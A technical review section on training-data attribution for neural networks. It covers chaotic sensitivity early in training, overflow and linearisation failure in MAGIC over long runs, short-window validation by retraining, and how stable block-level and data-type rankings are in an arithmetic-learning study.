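### Small changes early in training

Larger networks can be extremely sensitive to small changes at the start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image networks on CIFAR-10 with the same batches and random choices, after making a small change to one of each pair. In one version, the change was an extra gradient step, rescaled to a chosen size. They measured the loss along the straight line between the two trained networks. A rise in loss along this line, called a barrier, indicates that the networks ended up in different valleys of the loss.

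Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial weights' scale produced any barrier. Longer warm-up, larger batches and wider, shallower networks made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, although longer pretraining made it less stable for some language tasks.

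The distance between the paired networks did not grow exponentially, although a linear approximation with a steady growth rate would predict that it should. The curves for changes of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas in a linear system, halving the initial change would halve the distance at every later step.

A model with one parameter shows how a linear estimate can keep growing after the true effect has stopped. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2 as a toy example. It has a hilltop at 0 and minima at −1 and 1. Suppose the reference run starts exactly at 0, where the gradient is zero, and the counterfactual run starts at 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step Jacobian at the hilltop is 1.1, and the two runs separate as follows:

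| Steps | Linear estimate of the change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 75 | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 190,000 | 1.00 |

The true change stops growing when the counterfactual run reaches the minimum at 1, but the linear estimate keeps growing because it uses only the curvature at the hilltop. Jiménez-González and colleagues saw the same kind of limit in a small digit classifier. They changed every parameter by at most 10⁻⁸, and the distance between runs grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. This happened only at learning rates of roughly 1 to 10 and above, far higher than usual, so the experiment shows that growth can level off in this way but not how common this is in ordinary training.

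### Overflow in a full training run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters while they learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic. The models saw single operations and sequences such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test set was 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The researchers used MAGIC to estimate how removing each 512-token block of training data would change the loss on these problems.

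Lee and colleagues used Bergson, an open-source library described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). The library includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC and SOURCE. It also has a storage option that saves about √T checkpoints in a run of T steps, or about 175 for 30,518 steps, and recomputes each stretch between them once.

Bergson's MAGIC works well on short fine-tuning runs. When Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 400 subsets, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.257 for an influence function with EK-FAC. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain what happened over the full arithmetic run.

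The 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps. As MAGIC went back through them, the vector it carries grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the blocks ended up with scores that were infinite or undefined. The largest number that the standard 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the vector starts with a length of 1 and grows by 0.5% per step, the number of steps n before it passes this limit is

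n = ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.005) ≈ 88.7 / 0.00499 ≈ 17,800

The pass would then fail at about step 12,700 and leave the first 42% of training without usable scores, close to the share that Lee and colleagues observed. The growth is easy to overlook over a short stretch:

| Steps back | Growth at 0.4% per step | Growth at 0.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 147 |
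| 5,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30,518 | 8 × 10⁵² | 10⁶⁶ |

A 64-bit format could hold all these numbers, but the scores would still be useless. The largest finite score predicts that removing one block would change the loss by 5.5 × 10³⁰, while language model losses are normally a few nats or less.

### Why clipping did not restore the estimates

Lee and colleagues then modified the backward pass to clip the vector whenever it became too large. When they repeated an affected run exactly, the share of unusable scores fell from 25.3% to zero. But the scores computed with clipping barely predicted the results of retraining, with an LDS of 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each LDS comes from only 12 retrained subsets, which is too few to distinguish these values from zero, though a true correlation near 0.9 would be unlikely to produce values this low.

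The training Jacobian suggests why the vector u grows and why clipping fails. As u is carried backward through the training steps, it grows along the chaotic directions and stays the same or shrinks along the rest. Suppose u starts with a component of 1 along a direction that grows by 0.5% per step and a component of 100 along a direction that doesn't grow. The two components are equal after about 920 steps. After 5,000 steps, the first is about 700 million times the second, so the component that started larger is now a negligible part of u. Clipping normally shortens the whole vector without changing its direction, so it prevents overflow but can't restore the second component's share.

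The surviving part would also be the least reliable, because Belrose and Scherlis found that the linear approximation failed earliest along the most sensitive direction. The true effect of removing a block would level off, as in the one-parameter example, so the estimate would not match the network's actual response.

This explanation is an interpretation that combines two separate experiments. The training Jacobian came from a network about 18,000 times smaller than the language model and trained with a different optimizer. The language model's own training Jacobian would be far too large to compute. AdamW's division by the second moment may also have caused some of the growth. Without the small constant that MAGIC adds inside the square root, even a short window of training produced infinite or undefined scores. Lee and colleagues themselves relate the failure to the build-up of linearisation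 error that Deng and colleagues measured.

### Windows that matched retraining

MAGIC worked much better over short windows. For the 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues started from four saved checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps on new data and differentiated only through those steps. They then repeated each window 48 times, each time without a random 1% of the blocks, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predictions for eight test problems:

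| Stage of learning | Starting step | Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 1,510 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 2,114 | 17 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 2,718 | 89 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 4,530 | 174 | 0.991 |

The effects were tiny. The change in loss varied between removals with a standard deviation of 0.00027 in the first window and 0.000006 in the last. Confirming the predictions took 192 repeated windows, which together processed about 1.7 times as much data as the model's entire training run.

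The results for the 86-million-parameter model varied much more:

| Sequences per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.854 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

The estimate was clearly worse for longer windows, but batch size varied along with the number of steps in these tests. Every window with 512 sequences per step lasted 25 steps, and Lee and colleagues didn't run the 100-step version that would have separated the two factors. The three rows with 256 sequences per step come closest to isolating length, although a longer window also processes more data. According to Algoverse's *MathaMAGICal checkpoints*, a catalogue of the saved models, the main windows in this series started when the model could solve only one of the 200 problems.

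The growth rate from the full run is too low to explain the failure at 400 steps. At 0.5% per step, the vector would be only about seven times longer by then. Growth may have been faster in the windows, which used different training settings, or the linear approximation may have failed for another reason.

The linear estimate can stay accurate beyond a few hundred steps. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.91 on Chen and colleagues' image network, which was trained from scratch for 2,000 steps. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 130 million tokens of mainly biosecurity text, which takes about 1,000 steps if each token is used once. When they removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most important and retrained, the test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed tokens at random. This is an easier test than the LDS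 because it requires only a rough separation between important and unimportant tokens.

How many steps a linear estimate can handle therefore depends on how smooth training is. *MAGIC Attribution*, the Bergson library's guide to the method, recommends larger batches and gradient clipping during training, among other things, and sums up much of its advice as finding and controlling spikes in the training loss. A retraining test is still needed, because the scores look equally precise whether or not they are right.

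Lee and colleagues also tested a much simpler baseline, the dot product of each block's gradient with the gradient of the test loss at the window's first checkpoint. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.21 and 0.13 in two windows of the larger one. MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retrained models. The baseline's rankings did not predict the effect of removing those blocks, even though they looked plausible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful.

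The comparison shows that following the training steps can matter even when there are 100 or fewer. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the Jacobian product, because the baseline also ignores AdamW's rescaling and any change in the gradients after the first checkpoint. Lee and colleagues planned to test SOURCE as well, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit.

### Block rankings from one run to another

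Lee and colleagues' block rankings did not carry over to other runs, even when they were accurate for the run they came from. Rankings from four windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or the constant inside AdamW's square root had correlations of at most 0.09 with each other. Between runs with different seeds, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

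The scores still predicted the results well when Lee and colleagues retrained under the same settings, with LDS values of 0.84 and 0.96 for windows with a different optimizer or constant. The effects of individual blocks seem to differ greatly between runs, and Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to describe only a single run. The rankings also depended on the test problem. Within a single window, the rankings for the eight arithmetic problems had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.42 with one another.

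Patterns by type of data were much more stable. The arithmetic data came in four types: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. As the skill first appeared in the larger model, worked examples and isolated facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and about equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%. Web text had less than a quarter of its expected share of either group. Similar patterns appeared in other windows, across model sizes and training settings, though they weakened once the model had mastered the skill.

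Other work also suggests that the effects of broad types of data carry over between runs. In the Pythia models that Nishida and colleagues studied, patterns by subject were highly consistent when only the initial weights changed and somewhat less so when the data order changed. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the losses of language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters were highly correlated across a range of training datasets, even though the smaller model used 1/175 of the computation. Both results concern averages over many examples, where the effects of single examples may cancel out.

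### Removing a whole type of data

Being common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks shows that a type of data has strong effects, but not whether the model needs it. To find out, Lee and colleagues took the larger model at the point where it could solve 17 of the 200 problems and continued its training for eight epochs with 3,200 of 25,600 blocks missing. They used three seeds for each kind of removal:

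| Blocks removed | Average problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Web text | 163 |

Removing worked examples stopped the model from learning the skill. They were the only type of data in the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them for the format as much as for the arithmetic. The improvement after removing web text is hard to interpret because removing it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

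The four types of arithmetic ranked in the same order here as by their share of the most helpful blocks. Two unrelated rankings of only four types would match about one time in 24, and the differences from random removal were not statistically significant for code or for descriptions in words.

The scores did not predict the size of these effects. The average score for each type was close to zero because the scores of helpful and harmful blocks largely cancelled out, so adding them up would give little indication that removing all the worked examples would stop the model from learning. The linear estimates had been accurate for removing a random 1% of blocks over 100 steps, but this test removed every block of one type for eight epochs.
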